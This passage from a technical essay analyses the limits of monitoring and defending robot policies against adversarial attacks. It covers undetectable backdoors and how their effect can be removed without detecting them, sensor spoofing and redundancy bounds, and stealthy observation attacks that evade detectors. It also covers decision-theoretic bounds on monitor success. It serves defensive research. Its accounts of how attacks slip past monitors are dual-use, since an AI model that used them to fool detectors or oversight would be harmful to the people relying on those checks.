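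As Tramèr points out, the proof doesn't apply to patches. It needs a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, and patch size doesn't satisfy it. Two small patches in opposite corners change very little of an image, but the smallest single patch that covers both is almost as large as the whole image.

Tramèr's definition also counts a rejection as a success for the defender. A robot that rejected every attacked image would count as robust but complete no tasks. His classifier also treats each image separately, whereas a robot's errors can compound from one step to the next.

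### Repair without detection

A classifier has one correct label for each input, but a robot can often pick up a mug in several acceptable ways. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) prove that for classification, a defender who can detect a malicious input can also mitigate it, meaning produce a good output anyway, and vice versa. For tasks with many correct outputs, they construct cases, under cryptographic assumptions, in which mitigation is possible but detection is not.

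Backdoors are a simpler example. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026) defines an undetectable backdoor as one that leaves a model no efficient test can distinguish from an honestly trained one. But *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) shows how to remove a backdoor's effect without finding the backdoor.

Suppose the correct output is always three times the input, but a backdoor makes the model output 1,000 when the input is 7. The defender picks a random number, say 5, runs the model on 7 + 5 = 12 and on 5, and subtracts the second output from the first. The result is 36 − 15 = 21, the correct output for 7. The defender never learns that 7 was a trigger, and the randomly chosen inputs are unlikely to be triggers themselves.

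This works because the defender knows the correct rule is a simple multiplication. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* likewise assumes structure in the correct answers, for example that they are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. The defender doesn't need the model's parameters.

Nobody has a comparable formula for the right robot action given a camera image. Combining several outputs can also be dangerous when more than one action is correct. If the arm could pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the average of the two paths runs into the obstacle.

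"Undetectable" here also refers only to tests for telling the two models apart, so a monitor with other sensors may still notice a robot carrying the wrong object. The theorems show that repair without an alarm can be possible where detection isn't, so a limit on detectors doesn't automatically limit robustness-based defences.

### Correcting sensors takes twice the redundancy

For spoofed sensors, the theory is closer to physical control. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, study a system whose state x changes by a known linear rule:

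x_{t+1} = A x_t

y_t = C x_t + e_t

Here y_t denotes the sensor readings and e_t denotes the errors the attacker adds to them. The attacker controls a fixed set of at most q sensors and can add errors of any size. Known control inputs don't affect the result, so the equations leave them out.

Take two possible starting states and call the difference between them z. Count the sensors whose readings would differ between the two at any of T steps. Fawzi and colleagues prove that the defender can always recover the true state if and only if, for every z other than zero:

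**number of sensors that respond to z > 2q**

If only 2q sensors respond, the attacker can falsify half of them to match the wrong state. Half the readings then support each state, so it is impossible to tell from the readings which state is true.

Detection requires less, because an attack goes unnoticed only if all the readings fit some wrong state. To achieve this, the attacker must control every sensor that responds to the difference z between that state and the true one. A defender can therefore detect any attack that hides the true state if more than q sensors respond to every z. This condition follows from the same model by a short derivation, but it is not one of the propositions of Fawzi and colleagues.

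With identical position sensors, the two conditions give:

| Position sensors | Attacked sensors the defender can detect | Attacked sensors the defender can correct |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

If two sensors read 5 and 9 metres, a monitor can detect a problem but can't determine the position. If a third sensor reads 5 metres, the monitor can conclude that the position is 5 metres, provided at most one sensor is under attack.

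The total number of sensors can be misleading. In a drone with one GPS receiver and ten speed sensors, only the GPS responds to a constant shift in position. In this model, an attacker can add the same 20 metres to every GPS reading without being detected. If the defender knows where the drone started, they can detect the shift immediately, so a trusted starting point can matter more than extra speed sensors.

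Later papers call the requirement sparse observability, which means that the remaining readings must still determine the state after any 2q sensors are removed. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) is among the papers that add noise to the problem.

Fawzi and colleagues also show that if some controller that relies on the sensors can keep the system stable despite the attack, then the defender can recover the state. In this setting, detecting an attack is therefore not enough to control the system.

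The factor of two also appears in the other theorems. Tramèr's detector works at twice the distance of his classifier, and he traces this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. Certified masking is similar, in that *ViP* uses one mask at a time for detection and *PatchCleanser* uses two for recovery. The masking comparison is an analogy, and no single theorem covers all three cases.

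Much of the sensor theory does not apply to a robot arm, because no known matrix converts a mug's position into pixels and contact with objects makes the motion far from linear. If each camera counts as one sensor and nothing else responds to the mug's position, the theory requires three cameras to correct an attack on one. Yet masking restored most of OpenVLA's success with a single camera, because a patch controls only part of the image. A theory for robots would have to describe what the attacker controls in more detail than a list of compromised sensors does.

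The theorem also doesn't account for time. It addresses whether the defender can work out the state from T readings, but the arm could knock over the mug before the last reading arrives.

### Attacks that leave little to detect

Franzmeyer and colleagues study an attacker that tries to minimise an agent's reward by falsifying what it observes, while keeping the observations statistically close to normal. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of whole episodes as the agent normally observes them and the distribution under attack. This divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical.

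The KL divergence limits every possible detector. If α is the false-alarm rate per episode and β is the share of attacks missed, then:

α ln[α/(1 − β)] + (1 − α) ln[(1 − α)/β] ≤ KL

This is a standard theorem in statistics. With false alarms held at 5% of clean episodes, it gives the following limits:

| KL divergence per episode | Highest possible share of attacks detected |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5% |
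| 0.01 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 21% |
| 1 | 71% |

Staying hidden limits the damage an attacker can do. In one example, the environment starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 or state 2 with probability 2/3, and the agent reads the state and chooses one of two actions. Without an attack, its average reward is 1. An attacker who always reports the wrong state cuts this to 0, but the agent then reads "state 1" two-thirds of the time instead of one-third, which reveals the attack over many episodes. A perfectly hidden attacker always lies in state 1 and lies half the time in state 2. The agent still reads "state 1" one-third of the time, and its average reward is 1/6.

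In four simulated control tasks, a detector with a 3% false-alarm rate caught nearly all conventional attacks but very few hidden ones. Ten human participants judged videos of hidden attacks unsuspicious about as often as normal videos. Making the policies robust helped less as the attacks grew. Randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the inputs, improved performance under attack by an average of 61% at a small attack size and 15% at four times that size.

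These attackers could rewrite every observation, which someone with a printed patch can't do because the patch is in the image. Trusted joint sensors would also reveal an unusual movement, however normal the robot's camera images looked. To stay perfectly hidden, an attacker has to either control every channel that would reveal the damage or do damage that looks like ordinary bad luck. A slow GPS drift comes closer to this than any of the patches.

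### The best available response

None of these theorems gives the highest success rate a monitor could achieve. A general bound follows from ordinary decision theory, but it is not a published theorem about robots.

Fix a known attack and a moment of decision. Let O be everything the monitor has observed so far, and let 𝒜 be the set of available responses, including continuing. For each observation, the defender can do no better than choose the response with the highest chance of success. Therefore:

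**best defended success = E[ max over a in 𝒜 of P(success | O, a) ]**

E averages over the observations that occur under the attack. Any monitor, however complex, is a rule that assigns a response to each observation, so none can exceed this average. A monitor that always picks the best response reaches it.

Undefended success is the average of P(success | O, continue). If halting is the only alternative and counts as a failure, its chance of success is zero, so it can never beat continuing. The best defended success then equals undefended success. A monitor that halts the robot while the task could still succeed lowers the success rate, so the best monitor halts only when the task is already lost.

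The result also holds when the monitor can act at any step. Let V_t be the best achievable chance of success at step t. Then:

V_t = max{ best response now, E[V_{t+1} | O_t, wait] }

If halting is the only response, the value of the first option is always zero. Working backwards from the last step then shows that V_0 is again the undefended success rate. This bound is the most that any monitor could achieve, whereas the identity for a fixed attack gives the change produced by one particular monitor.

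Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues define a quantity closely related to this bound, the highest success rate achievable from a saved state. Their value assumes access to the complete state of the simulator and the policy, whereas a real monitor has only its observations, which may not distinguish two situations that need different responses.

In an invented example, a robot drops a mug in half the attacked episodes. A recovery script succeeds in 80% of those episodes, and continuing without it always fails. In the other half, the robot still holds the mug, and continuing succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 40% for the script. A monitor flags 80% of the episodes with a dropped mug and 20% of the other episodes.

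| Defence | Success under attack |
|---|---:|
| Halt at every alarm | 36% |
| No defence | 45% |
| Run the script in every episode | 60% |
| Run the script at every alarm | 72% |
| Run the script exactly when the mug has dropped | 85% |

The alarm adds 12 points, from 60% with the best response that ignores the observations to 72% with the best use of them. This is the fair comparison between a monitor and a defence that is always on. A better monitor could add at most another 13 points, bringing the total to 85%. Going above that would need a better response.

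### When the attacker moves second

The bound assumes a known attack, which favours the defender, and the two-state example shows by how much. If the right action earns 2 in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2, and a wrong action earns nothing, the example reproduces the averages of 1, 0 and 1/6 that Franzmeyer and colleagues give.

| Agent's rule | No attack | Hidden attack | Worst attack on this rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
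| Trust the reading | 1 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Always choose the action for state 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Do the opposite of what the reading suggests | 0 | 5/6 | 0 |

An agent certain that it faces the hidden attack can raise its average reward from 1/6 to 5/6, even though no monitor can detect the attack. But it would earn nothing on clean episodes with the same rule, and it can't switch rules between attacked and clean episodes because the readings look the same in both. If the agent knows only how often attacks occur, trusting the reading is best when up to 40% of episodes are attacked, ignoring it is best from 40% to 80%, and reversing it is best above 80%.

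If the attacker can choose an attack after learning the rule, the most that the agent can guarantee is 2/3. In general:

max over defences of (min over attacks of success) ≤ min over attacks of (max over defences of success)

This inequality is a standard theorem. The left side is what a defender can guarantee against an adaptive attacker. The right side is the lowest known-attack bound across all attacks. A low bound for even one attack therefore limits every defence, but a high bound doesn't imply anything about other attacks.

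### What has to be specified

The bound has no value until someone fills in its terms, and a claim that "monitors can't help" may fail if any of them changes:

- The responses, including defences that are always on. Adding an option never lowers the bound, because the defender can ignore it, so a claim that no monitor helps applies only to a stated list.
- The observations, and which of them the attacker can falsify. A trusted joint sensor can raise the bound without any change to the policy.
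- The delay between an observation and the response to it. The arm keeps moving in the meantime, so the response starts from a different state.
- The attacker's knowledge and aim. Someone who wants to stop production may prefer to trigger alarms than to mislead the policy.
- The costs of harm, lost time and false alarms, along with the share of episodes under attack.

Costs can reverse the result about halting. Let a completed task be worth 1, a safe halt 0 and a harmful failure −h. If the robot would complete the task with probability s and do harm with probability m, continuing is worth s − hm, treating the two as separate outcomes. Halting is then the better choice whenever:

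**s < h × m**

The finding that halting never helps is therefore a fact about counting completed tasks.

Delay is the term that existing theorems come closest to covering, but their results can't yet be combined with the experimental ones. Change-detection theory gives a minimum average delay, and the patch-removal experiment by Wu and colleagues gives the success rate after each delay. For the hard-to-recognise patch in the earlier example, the minimum average delay was 6.9 readings, and only 36% of the Long tasks were recoverable after five action chunks. Combining these figures directly would suggest a limit below 36%.

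That step isn't valid, because an average delay doesn't determine average success. A detector that caught half the attacks at onset and the other half 14 readings later would have an average delay of seven. Perfect repair at onset saved about 78% of those tasks, so this detector would save at least 39% overall, which is more than a detector that always took seven readings would save. A theorem would need the whole distribution of delays. It would also need a rule for how much harm a patch can do at a given level of evidence, and nobody has measured that relationship for a VLA model.
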